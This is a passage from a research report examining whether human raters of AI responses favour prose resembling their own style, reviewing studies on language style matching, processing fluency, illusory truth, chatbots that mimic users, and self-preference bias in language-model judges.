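In both studies, people whose function words matched more closely did not report feeling noticeably more alike or happier together. LSM's correlation with perceived similarity was only 0.06 among the speed daters, and its correlation with satisfaction was 0.11 among the couples. If raters behaved in the same way, they could be drawn to responses that resemble their prose without noticing the resemblance, and asking them would not reveal it. However, LSM may measure how engaged two people are with each other, in which case it has little to do with resemblance between writers.

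A larger analysis also casts doubt on the speed-dating result. It covered 174 four-minute dates, more than four times as many, and found no relation between language style and interest in dating the partner. People may adapt their language on a date whether or not they are interested. The evidence from outside romance is also correlational. Durandard and colleagues cite studies in which coworkers liked each other more when their styles aligned, and other research has linked LSM to more cohesive groups and to hostage negotiations that ended peacefully.

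### Three explanations for matching and liking

Ireland's dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, distinguishes three reasons why two people might both like each other and use function words at similar rates. They may have converged during the conversation because they were interested in each other. They may have written and spoken alike before they met, because people with similar backgrounds, attitudes and personalities tend to use function words in similar ways. Or one of them may have a typical style, which is close to most people's, including the partner's, and which listeners may like because it is easy to process.

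Only a preference based on prior similarity, where the writing already resembles the rater's own, is the own-style effect this report examines. Convergence is a separate explanation because it requires a partner who adapts to the other person's style. Liking a typical style is also separate, because such a style appeals to everyone and the preference is therefore a shared taste.

Ireland measured all three in brief conversations between men and women. In four-minute face-to-face meetings, both sexes were more eager to contact a partner when their styles had converged more. In eight-minute online chats, this held for men but not for women. Prior similarity predicted interest only among men in the face-to-face study, who were more interested in women whose usual style was like their own. Ireland had expected convergence to predict liking over and above the other two measures, and the results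 mostly support this.

This matters a good deal for the kettle example. The LSM literature is weaker evidence that people prefer their own style than it first appears. The part of it that separates a person's usual style from her behaviour in conversation has only one positive result, for one sex in one of two studies. That result did not appear in the online chats, which are closer to a rater's work because they are written.

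### Computers with a personality

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether similarity-attraction extends to computers, which matters here because raters are judging machine-written text. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each work on a problem with a computer. For half of them, the computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. For the other half, it used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both versions gave the same information, and every line was written in advance.

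People rated a computer more competent when its personality matched theirs, by about one standard deviation according to the published statistics. They also found it friendlier, enjoyed the interaction more and were more satisfied with their own performance. Neither of the two computers seemed more competent overall.

Of the experiments described so far, this one has the best design for this question. It varied the style while keeping the content fixed, and the same style did better with one kind of person and worse with another, which a shared taste cannot explain. (People do share some tastes about confidence. Banu and Vogel (2026), in *Gendered language and liking*, cite an analysis of online support forums in which people preferred "I think the answer is this" to a flat statement.) Still, there were only about 12 people in each combination of person and computer, and small studies that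 find an effect tend to overstate it. Whether the computer went first or second may have mattered as much as its wording. Nass and colleagues also measured personality with a questionnaire, and people who score as dominant do not necessarily write in commands.

Nass and Kwan Min Lee later tested the effect of matching personalities without a conversation, in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (2001). Extroverts and introverts visited a bookselling website where a synthetic voice with an extroverted or introverted manner read reviews aloud. People preferred the voice that matched their personality, and they also rated the reviews it read and the reviewer more highly. So a resemblance in manner can affect how people judge a text, even when the manner is plainly artificial and has nothing to do with the text's merits. Prose style may not have the same effect, because it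 is much harder to notice than a loud voice.

### From a conversation to a vote

A rater's task differs from these experiments in several ways. She often judges a response to someone else's prompt, so neither she nor the response has adapted to the other. She also knows that a machine wrote it, and her instructions are to choose the better response, not the author she likes.

Convergence, the explanation with the most support in Ireland's data, mostly does not apply when raters read other people's exchanges. Such a rater is a bystander, and Banu and Vogel cite research in which a speaker's responsiveness, which pleases the person spoken to, had no effect on third-party observers. Convergence could still matter when raters converse with the model before voting, as they do in arenas and did in the PRISM study.

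People may also favour those who resemble them because they expect such people to like them. This explanation looks weak for raters too, because a rater comparing two anonymous answers about limescale has little reason to wonder what either author thinks of her. Some social response to machines is still possible, since Nass's participants found a computer friendlier when it matched them.

A response that resembles a rater's own writing can be rewarding even if it has no author. If a terse rater has spent years telling colleagues to cut their adverbs, a good answer without adverbs rewards her by confirming that she was right. This effect is hard to distinguish from a belief about good writing that shapes both her prose and her votes, though the difference may not matter for correcting the votes.

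The explanation that best fits the rater's task is that people infer good qualities in those who write as they do, because raters are told to judge quality. A rater who writes briskly when she knows a subject may take brisk sentences as a sign that their writer knows it too. Knowing that a model can produce any style on request should weaken this inference, but people do not always act on what they know about machines.

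Both of these routes should work mainly through habits that the rater notices and cares about. Montoya and Horton's finding that salience and centrality matter is consistent with this. The terse rater should then prefer responses that match her own writing in length and directness, but show almost no preference on habits she has no opinion about, such as leaving out an optional "that". If she did favour her own habit in such a case, the more likely explanation would be that she finds it easier to read.

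Some evidence from written advice and advertising seems to support a preference for writing that resembles one's own. According to *The influence of the language style of the anchor*, patients using online consultations gave doctors better ratings when an abstract question got an abstract answer and a specific question got a specific one. This is close to a rater scoring responses to her own prompts, but someone who asks a specific question usually wants a specific answer, so the match may have made the answer itself better. *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching* cites a finding that product reviews led to more purchases when their style matched that of the group interested in the product. A match with a group's average style could reflect a shared taste, and the finding doesn't show which individuals were persuaded.

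### When resemblance does nothing, or lowers the score

Evaluators can also be harder on work that is close to their own. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a grant competition run as an experiment with a US medical school. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 research proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without being told who had written them. Because several people scored each proposal, the analysis could control for its overall quality.

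Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did. This is a large gap, since scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after removing average differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's problems and limitations. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

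This shows that judges can score work lower because it is close to their own expertise, and the same mechanism could apply to prose. It does not refute an own-style preference, because sharing expertise is different from sharing a style. A rater who edits her own drafts severely knows the weaknesses of terse writing, such as a missing step or an abrupt tone, and may spot them faster in a terse response than in a chatty one. Familiarity and expertise could also cancel out. For example, a plumber may like an answer about boilers because it sounds familiar but mark it down because she can see what is wrong with it.

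*A Match Made in Language* (2026) comes closest to the test a rater study would need, though it used health messages instead of assistant responses. The researchers worked out the language habits of 191 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 to 15, from their WhatsApp conversations. The adolescents then judged 22 pairs of Instagram-style messages, where the two messages in each pair differed in one category of language. This design has most of what the LSM studies lack: writing that people produced for their own purposes, a choice between two texts, and judges who had not conversed with the author.

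The results were inconclusive on whether the adolescents preferred messages closer to their own style. There was moderate evidence that similarity did not affect how effective they thought the messages were, which is closer to a judgment of quality. They did agree with one another in liking positive messages and simple words. However, changing one category imitates a person's style only weakly, while two full responses from different models can differ in dozens of ways at once. This is the best available test of weak resemblance, but a stronger resemblance might still have an effect.

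## Why familiar prose may seem truer and better

A rater may have no opinion about whether a sentence needs an optional "that" but still find the version she would have written easier to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. It could explain a preference for one's own style without assuming that the rater likes the author. The terse rater reads prose like her own with slightly less effort, but doesn't notice why. Because she is judging an answer about limescale, she attributes the ease to the answer, which seems clearer or more likely to be right.

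*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease is often a fair clue to quality. People go wrong because they notice the feeling of ease more readily than its source. The rater is right to reward the short kettle answer if it reads easily because it is well organised. But if it reads easily because she has written sentences like it for twenty years, the person who asked about the kettle will not find it as easy to read.

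### Repeated statements

The best-studied source of ease is repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had people rate their confidence that each of 60 plausible claims about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts was true or false. Few college students would have known the answers. People gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. They came to rate the claims that appeared in every session as more likely to be true, whether or not they were true. Ratings did not change across sessions for claims that appeared only once.

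People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations when repeated statements were compared with new ones, and about 0.4 when a statement's second rating was compared with its first. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies and 31,184 participants. It found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and its estimate after correcting for them was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a repeated statement would score higher than a new one about 60% of the time, which would be enough to matter in a rater's votes.

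Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it to be. Some evidence suggests that emotion also plays a part. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded 75 people's facial muscle activity as they judged new and repeated statements. Their emotional reactions to the repeated statements predicted how true they judged those statements to be.

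However, repeating a statement repeats its content as well as its wording. Ye and colleagues compared studies that repeated statements word for word with studies that reworded them but kept the meaning. The effect was 0.36 for exact repetition and 0.63 for rewording. The difference was not significant, though only 16 of the 366 estimates came from reworded statements. People apparently don't need to see the same words again for a claim to seem truer. One theory is that encountering a claim strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, so the claim seems more coherent the next time. If this explains most of the illusory truth effect, the effect is poor evidence about style. An answer about limescale written in the terse rater's own style may still contain claims that are new to her.

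### Legibility, rhyme and long words

Experiments that change only the form of a text are closer to the kettle example. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true at about the chance rate. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, a third of the size of the repetition effect.

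Rhyme seems to have a similar effect. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people judged unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", to be more accurate than unrhymed versions with the same meaning. The difference shrank when they cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

Psychology in Action describes an experiment from *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) in which Oppenheimer made two more complicated versions of applicants' personal statements. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in one version, and a third of them in the other. Undergraduates were most willing to admit applicants with the original statements and least willing to admit those with the most complicated ones.

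Swapping in the longest synonyms probably makes prose worse as well as harder to read, so the undergraduates may have been reacting to bad writing. Another experiment largely avoids this problem. According to Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent*, Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract and replaced every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Mechanical substitution should have damaged this text too, but readers thought the simplified version's author was more intelligent. Oppenheimer also found that reading difficulty statistically accounted for the lower ratings of texts with complex words, and that people judged an author less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font.

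These results mostly show a shared taste for simple words. They could still support a preference for one's own style, because how easy a text is to read depends on the reader as well as the text. A barrister who often writes "notwithstanding" probably reads it without effort, so if ease of reading drives her judgment, she should mind the word less than an engineer would. Oppenheimer would have needed to compare readers by their own vocabulary to test this.

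However, most undergraduates in the paper admitted to making their vocabulary more complex to seem intelligent, and the readers who marked complex vocabulary down were also undergraduates. They may not have been the same people, and padding an essay is not the same as having a natural style. Even so, this suggests that people don't necessarily enjoy reading the kind of prose they produce.

### When ease makes no difference

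Later evidence has weakened the finding that statements in legible colours seem truer. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them to be truer. An earlier study had suggested that the crucial condition was for an easy statement to come as a surprise after several hard ones, but contrast had no effect on truth judgments in that case either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

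This result is a problem for the fluency explanation, because reading became easier without the expected change in judgment. Evidence that raters read their own style faster would therefore not be enough to show that they vote for it.

Accents are a closer parallel to a rater's own style than colours are, because the same accent can be easy for one listener and hard for another. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list familiarity with a speaker's accent among the things that make information easier to process, along with contrast, handwriting and print fonts. They cite Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar, who reported that people believed trivia less when they heard it in a foreign accent. Some later experiments have failed to find this effect, so it is weak evidence. Even if the effect is real, listeners may be reacting to the speaker being foreign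 rather than to the effort of understanding the accent.

People can also discount ease when they notice its source. *The Trajectory of Truth* argues that when repetition is conspicuous, people may correctly attribute the ease to having seen the statement before. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, the text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author. Readers overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the author more favorably instead of less.

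If raters prefer familiar prose because it is easier to read, the preference should therefore be strongest for habits they don't notice, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. The terse rater can see that an answer is short, and may allow for her preference for short answers. She is much less likely to notice that its sentences put the condition last, as hers do. An experiment that varied both noticeable and unnoticed habits could help distinguish the two explanations.

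Other evidence can outweigh ease of processing. When studies gave people signs that a statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, the average effect of repetition reversed to −0.18 in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Most experiments on ease use statements that people cannot check, but a rater can often look up the facts about limescale. Even so, Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the illusory truth effect persisted among people who knew the relevant facts and among people paid to be accurate. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

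Judging truth early seems to reduce the effect, which was only 0.10 when people had assessed each statement's truth the first time they saw it, compared with 0.47 when they had just read or heard it. Raters do assess what they read, but this may come too late for the terse rater, who became familiar with her own style by writing emails long before anyone asked her to judge whether answers in that style were true.

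Experience might even reverse the preference. Ye and colleagues also describe research in which the truth effect reversed after people learned to associate ease with falsehood. A professional rater who spends months catching errors in smooth, confident answers might learn the same association and come to distrust prose that reads too easily.

### Is one's own style easier to read?

None of these experiments compared prose in a reader's own style with prose in someone else's. A reader plausibly finds her own style easier, because people read predictable words faster and her own habits ought to be predictable to her. But people learn what to expect mostly by reading, and most people read far more than they write. The terse rater, who gets many long, friendly emails from her colleague, may find his style nearly as easy as her own, and both of them may find ordinary newspaper prose easier than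 either of their styles.

A language model can put a number on predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, use a surprise score, which is the average negative log-probability that a model *m* gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For a response *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*,

$$S_m(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

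A low score means that the text is predictable to that model. To adapt this to a person, a researcher could take a general model, train a copy of it further on rater *i*'s own writing, and subtract:

$$F_i(y) = S_{\text{general}}(y \mid x) - S_i(y \mid x)$$

*F* is positive when training on a rater's prose makes the response more predictable. Suppose the general model gives the short kettle answer a score of 3.0, the copy trained on the terse rater's emails gives it 2.7, and the copy trained on her colleague's gives it 3.1. Then *F* is 0.3 for her and −0.1 for him. Both values use the same general-model score, so they differ only because the two raters write differently.

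The subtraction has a precedent in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, which compares how predictable a story is to a model before and after training. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that a text can look more surprising just because it is short, since the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict. A story containing only the word "Silence" scored 6.2. The same problem would affect the kettle answers, but putting the prompt before the text, as the formula does, reduces it.

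A researcher could test the first step by checking whether people spend less time per word on responses with a higher *F*, after allowing for general predictability. Reading time would be a better measure than raters' own reports of ease, because someone who likes an answer may say it was easy to read. A personal model would need plenty of text, preferably years of emails. With only a thousand words, it might capture the rater's favourite subjects but little of her style.

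### AI judges and predictable text

When the judge is a language model, a researcher can calculate how familiar a text is to it from the probabilities it assigns to the text, without building a separate model of the judge.

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favoured their own outputs, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggested a simpler cause than self-recognition. A model may just favour text that it can easily predict, which includes its own.

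In one study, eight models judged pairs of responses on which visitors to a public arena had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest of any model, and three of the eight underrated their own answers. But the gap probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so it was usually the better one, and some of the votes against it were presumably mistakes that a fair judge would also have disagreed with.

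Wataoka and colleagues then compared the verdicts of the six models whose probabilities they could obtain with how predictable each model found the responses. Most tended to prefer the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than human voters. For a given difference in predictability, four of the six were about as likely to choose another model's text as their own. The analysis doesn't explain GPT-4's bias, which was the largest, because GPT-4 was not among the six.

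Better measurement has since reduced some estimates of self-preference. On one set of mathematics problems, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied a correction that cut the estimate from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 29.4% to a statistically insignificant 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every AI judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they must have been responding mainly to something in the text.

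*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful of these experiments for the question of own style. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments using four families of models. No judge rated its own text, but some responses came from another model in the judge's family. They compared how different judges rated the same responses. Qwen's responses, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Across the four families, support was on average 6.7 points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the response.

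Text from the judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with an average surprise score of 0.69 compared with 1.38 for other text, which means each token was about twice as probable. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, though the remaining effect was still significant. Similarity between the judge's and the candidate's texts, as measured by a general-purpose embedding, did not predict the verdicts. That embedding mostly captures meaning and broad style and could have missed smaller habits. A human study that measured resemblance only with embeddings could therefore miss an effect that works through predictability.

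Awuni and colleagues warn that the 61% is not a causal share. Something else about same-family text could make it both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes the text.

The rewriting experiment in *Beyond the Surface*, described earlier, put both models' answers into one style. This cut self-preference substantially in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 8.4% to 5.9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the effect of style varies with the judge. The researchers also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data. Self-preference in these models was 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% in versions that their developers had trained on different data. One possible explanation is that the shared data gave the two models similar habits, which made each model's answers more predictable to the other, but the study did not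 measure predictability.

Predictability doesn't explain every bias either. In tests with answers in English and Chinese, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between a judge's preferences and differences in predictability, about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still leaned toward English when the two answers were equally predictable.

Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether a model that learns to write more predictably also comes to prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. This stage turns a raw model into an assistant, partly by using preference data that may itself favour familiar text. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories, and a model from the other family measured how surprising each family's stories were. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the raw model's,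 and the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% to 25% less surprising. When measured with the same family's trained model, stories from later stages of post-training were also increasingly familiar.

The models hardly changed as judges. Each compared 200 pairs of stories from the other model family. When they were asked which story was better, training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point in the main estimates. With only ten writing prompts, the experiment could still have missed a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Evidently, a model's writing can change a lot without much change in which stories it prefers. Since no judge read its own family's stories, the experiment doesn't show whether training strengthens a model's preference for its own style.

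The researchers also tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and could not do it reliably. When they made the model choose its words more randomly, the stories became less predictable, but some no longer made sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Nik Khah and Bahreini themselves read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that favours predictable prose may therefore often pick the better story.

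### From AI judges to people

AI judges can favour text like their own without knowing who wrote it. This makes it more plausible that people could too, but there is good reason to expect a smaller effect in people. A model reads and writes with the same probabilities, so the text it is likely to write is also predictable to it. What a person writes is much less closely tied to what they find predictable. The terse rater reads thousands of words a day by other people, and could find their style predictable without writing that way.

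A model's training could link predictable text to favourable verdicts directly, without the model feeling ease or mistaking it for truth. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that surprising text often comes from subjects the judge understands poorly. For people, the explanation depends on a feeling of ease. Raters can sometimes notice the source of that feeling and correct for it, and experiments on AI judges can't show how often they would.

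Awuni and colleagues' method is more applicable here than their numbers. In the experiment proposed earlier, with 100 terse and 100 expansive writers, researchers could also record how long each person spends reading each response. If people favour responses that resemble their own writing, and the preference shrinks after accounting for reading time, ease of reading is probably part of the explanation. If it doesn't shrink, liking or beliefs about good writing become more likely explanations. But reading time is a rough measure of ease, because people also slow down for text they enjoy.

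## Experiments in which a chatbot matched its user

In the 1990s, Nass and colleagues had to write every line in advance to make a computer sound dominant or submissive. A language model can change its manner on instruction, so researchers can now build a chatbot that matches each user. Experiments with such chatbots are closer to a rater's situation than the studies of couples are, because participants judge text that they know a model wrote. But participants hold a conversation and then rate it, while a rater usually compares two finished responses.

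### Feeling similar and liking the conversation

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between chatbots and 39 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In half the conversations, people described an emotional experience and the chatbot was meant to listen sympathetically. In the other half, they asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, and each conversation had about 20 messages. Afterwards, people answered several questions on a five-point scale, including "Was the dialogue preferable for you?" and "Was the system's speaking style similar to yours?"

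Answers to these two questions correlated at 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the informational ones. Both figures are well above 0.39, the average correlation between perceived similarity and attraction in Montoya, Horton and Kirchner's meta-analysis of studies of people.

These high correlations may partly reflect a halo effect, in which someone who enjoyed a conversation rates everything about it highly. Other answers show signs of this. People who found the chatbot's information more consistent also found its style more like their own (0.46 and 0.38), although consistent information has little to do with sounding like the user. In the emotional conversations, preference was about as closely related to how understanding the chatbot seemed (0.74) as to how similar its style seemed. In the informational ones, preference was more closely related to how engaging the conversation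 was (0.80) than to similarity of style.

The published correlations allow a rough correction. Write *p* for preference, *s* for perceived similarity and *e* for how understanding the chatbot seemed. The correlation between preference and similarity with *e* held constant is

$$r_{ps \cdot e} = \frac{r_{ps} - r_{pe}\,r_{se}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pe}^2)(1 - r_{se}^2)}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.74 \times 0.66}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.74^2)(1 - 0.66^2)}} \approx 0.52$$

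The same correction for engagement lowers the correlation for informational conversations from 0.67 to about 0.41. A moderate association remains, but one five-point question is unlikely to capture all of a halo effect. The 39 people also supplied about eight conversations each, so anyone who habitually gives high ratings will have raised every correlation. Comparing each person's conversations only with one another would remove the effect of that habit, and the dataset is public.

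Numaya and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot was told to match the user's style, told to differ from it, or given no instruction about style. The table gives the average perceived similarity for each condition.

| Instruction | GPT-4o, emotional | Llama, emotional | GPT-4o, informational | Llama, informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user | 3.59 | 3.38 | 3.86 | 4.13 |
| None | 2.61 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 3.89 |
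| Differ from the user | 3.60 | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.87 |

In the emotional conversations, a chatbot told to differ from its users seemed at least as similar to them as one told to match them. In the informational conversations, similarity roughly followed the intended order, but the gap between matching and differing was only 0.15 points for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o averaged 2.61 for perceived similarity when it had no style instruction, a full point lower than when it was told to be different from the user. Each average covers only about 26 conversations, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Perhaps any instruction about the user's style made GPT-4o respond more closely to what the user had said, and people perceived this as similarity.

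The instructions barely changed how similar the chatbot seemed, so comparing them can't show how similarity affects preference. The correlation of 0.75 could arise because people like a chatbot that sounds like them, or because liking a chatbot makes it seem to sound more like them.

### What outsiders could see

For 96 of the conversations, 50 emotional and 46 informational, Numaya and colleagues asked three other people to read the text and answer the same questions as if they had been the user. The outsiders' average similarity rating correlated with the user's own preference at −0.19 in the emotional conversations and 0.19 in the informational ones. Neither correlation is significant. (The paper's text gives 0.28 for the informational conversations, but its table lists that figure for a different pair of questions.) The outsiders' similarity ratings also didn't match the users' own, with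 correlations of −0.28 in the emotional conversations and 0.01 in the informational ones.

The data are too weak to show that people want a chatbot to feel similar to them but don't care whether it actually is. With 46 conversations, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.45.

A worse problem is that the outsiders barely agreed with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance-level agreement, they scored below 0.25 on every question. On stylistic similarity they scored −0.07 for the emotional conversations and 0.09 for the informational ones. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one outsider's rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three gives

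$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

With a measure this noisy, the study would be expected to find a correlation of at most about 0.48, the square root of the measure's reliability, even if preference depended only on true similarity. The observed correlation of 0.19 is roughly 40% of that maximum. For the emotional conversations, the outsiders' agreement was no better than chance, so their ratings cannot show whether similarity matters.

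One conversation, about tax returns, suggests why users and outsiders disagreed. The user rated the chatbot's style 2 out of 5 for similarity, and the outsiders gave it 4.33. Numaya and colleagues think the user started out formal and had to adjust to a chatbot that kept saying "Ah" and "huh", while the outsiders noticed how alike the two sounded later on. But the chatbot had also wrongly guessed that something had gone wrong with the taxes, and then that the user had left them to the last minute. The user had to correct it both times, and a person in that position may give low marks on everything.

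In the other conversation, about a surprise birthday party, the chatbot expressed delight for the user. The user rated its style 5, while the outsiders rated it 2.67. The user may have been rating the chatbot's warmth.

GPT-4o also scored all the conversations for stylistic similarity. Its scores correlated at only 0.17 with the users' perceived similarity, but at 0.27 with their preference in the informational conversations, which is some evidence that measured similarity is associated with preference. However, GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the outsiders' preferences (0.47) than with their ratings of similarity (0.22). It may have been scoring how well the conversation went, as the users seem to have done.

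### A chatbot with the user's personality

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) describes a manipulation that people did respond to. In each of three experiments, every participant chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model, knowing that both were AI. In the first two, the researchers told participants the aim was to see whether they would get along with the chatbot if it were a real person. Participants then rated six statements about each version from −2 to +2, and the average was their affiliation score.

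In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The 89 participants preferred the calm version, giving it an average score of 0.61, compared with −0.20 for the anxious version. But the more anxious people were, the higher they scored the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30), while their anxiety made no significant difference to how they scored the calm one.

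The second experiment, with 97 participants, compared an extroverted version with an introverted one, and neither was significantly more popular. More extroverted participants gave the extroverted version higher scores (0.28), but extroversion was unrelated to scores for the introverted version (0.02). In both experiments, scores differed between people in the direction that similarity-attraction predicts, but only for one of the two versions.

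In the third experiment, which was preregistered, a hundred people completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers then gave one version of GPT-4.1 the participant's own profile and another version the exact opposite. People felt more affiliation with the version that had their own profile, by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% favoured it.

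A good alternative explanation for this result is that participants preferred the chatbots with their own profiles because those chatbots were nicer. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the opposite of a typical participant's profile is rather unpleasant. When another copy of GPT-4 classified the messages by tone, the matched chatbots had sent more positive messages, by one standard deviation, and fewer negative ones, by 0.74 standard deviations.

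A little algebra shows how far this could go. Let *m* be a participant's five trait scores, each between −2 and 2, so that the opposite profile is −*m*. Suppose that everyone likes the same traits, with weights *w*, and that their own personality has no influence on what they like. A participant's preference for the matching version is then

$$w \cdot m - w \cdot (-m) = 2\,w \cdot m$$

This is positive on average as long as the typical participant has traits that people generally like. Similarity need not matter at all.

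Now suppose instead that only similarity matters, and that appeal falls with the squared distance between the two profiles at a rate β, as in the earlier model of votes. The matching version is at distance 0 and the opposite version at distance 2‖*m*‖, so the preference is

$$0 - \big(-\beta\,\lVert 2m \rVert^2\big) = 4\beta\,\lVert m \rVert^2$$

Reversing the sign of every personality score doesn't change how similar a person and a chatbot are. So if people prefer chatbots that resemble them, very disagreeable people should prefer a disagreeable chatbot as strongly as very agreeable people prefer an agreeable one. If everyone prefers agreeable company instead, disagreeable people should choose the agreeable chatbot.

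Castiello and colleagues found that agreeable people favoured the matching version more than others did, which suggests that shared taste played a part. People also favoured the matching version more when the two profiles were further apart, as the preregistration had predicted. Both explanations fit this result, since in most samples the people with the most extreme profiles will be those who describe themselves as very agreeable, very conscientious and so on.

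Comparing each person's own profile with another participant's, instead of with its opposite, would have avoided the problem, because every profile would have appeared equally often as a match and as a mismatch. The first two experiments are less vulnerable to it. Everyone met the same two chatbots, so a difference in niceness between them cannot explain why people of different personalities reacted differently. But those experiments were not preregistered, and their effects were modest.

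Another difficulty is that a third of the affiliation score measures perceived similarity. Two of its six statements are "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they were different from me", which is reverse-scored. People could therefore raise the score just by noticing that the chatbot shared their personality, without liking it any better. In the second experiment, Castiello and colleagues trace the effect mainly to these feelings of similarity and difference. However, the score correlated at 0.89 with an established questionnaire about connection during conversations, so it does seem to measure more than whether people noticed the similarity.

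These chatbots differed in content as well as style. Words such as "adventure" and "climbing" were distinctive of the extroverted chatbot, and "quiet" and "reading" of the introverted one. An extrovert may have enjoyed talking to the extroverted chatbot because it seemed to share their interest in climbing. Such shared interests are similar to the shared attitudes in Byrne's experiments, but they are unlikely to come up in a response about limescale.

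Another experiment supports the suspicion that shared taste can look like a preference for similarity. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) had 150 people plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot whose five personality traits were all low, all medium or all high. People whose own profiles were closer to the chatbot's rated it more favourably on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

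But the medium chatbot was also the most popular, and it was closest to most people. Its median closeness was about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.54 for the high chatbot and 0.30 for the low one. After Rahman and Desai controlled for which chatbot a person had used, closeness significantly predicted only ratings of trust, and only barely (*p* = 0.049). The estimates were still in the expected direction, and the study was too small to detect a weak effect. But most of the original correlation may be due to nearly everyone liking the medium chatbot.

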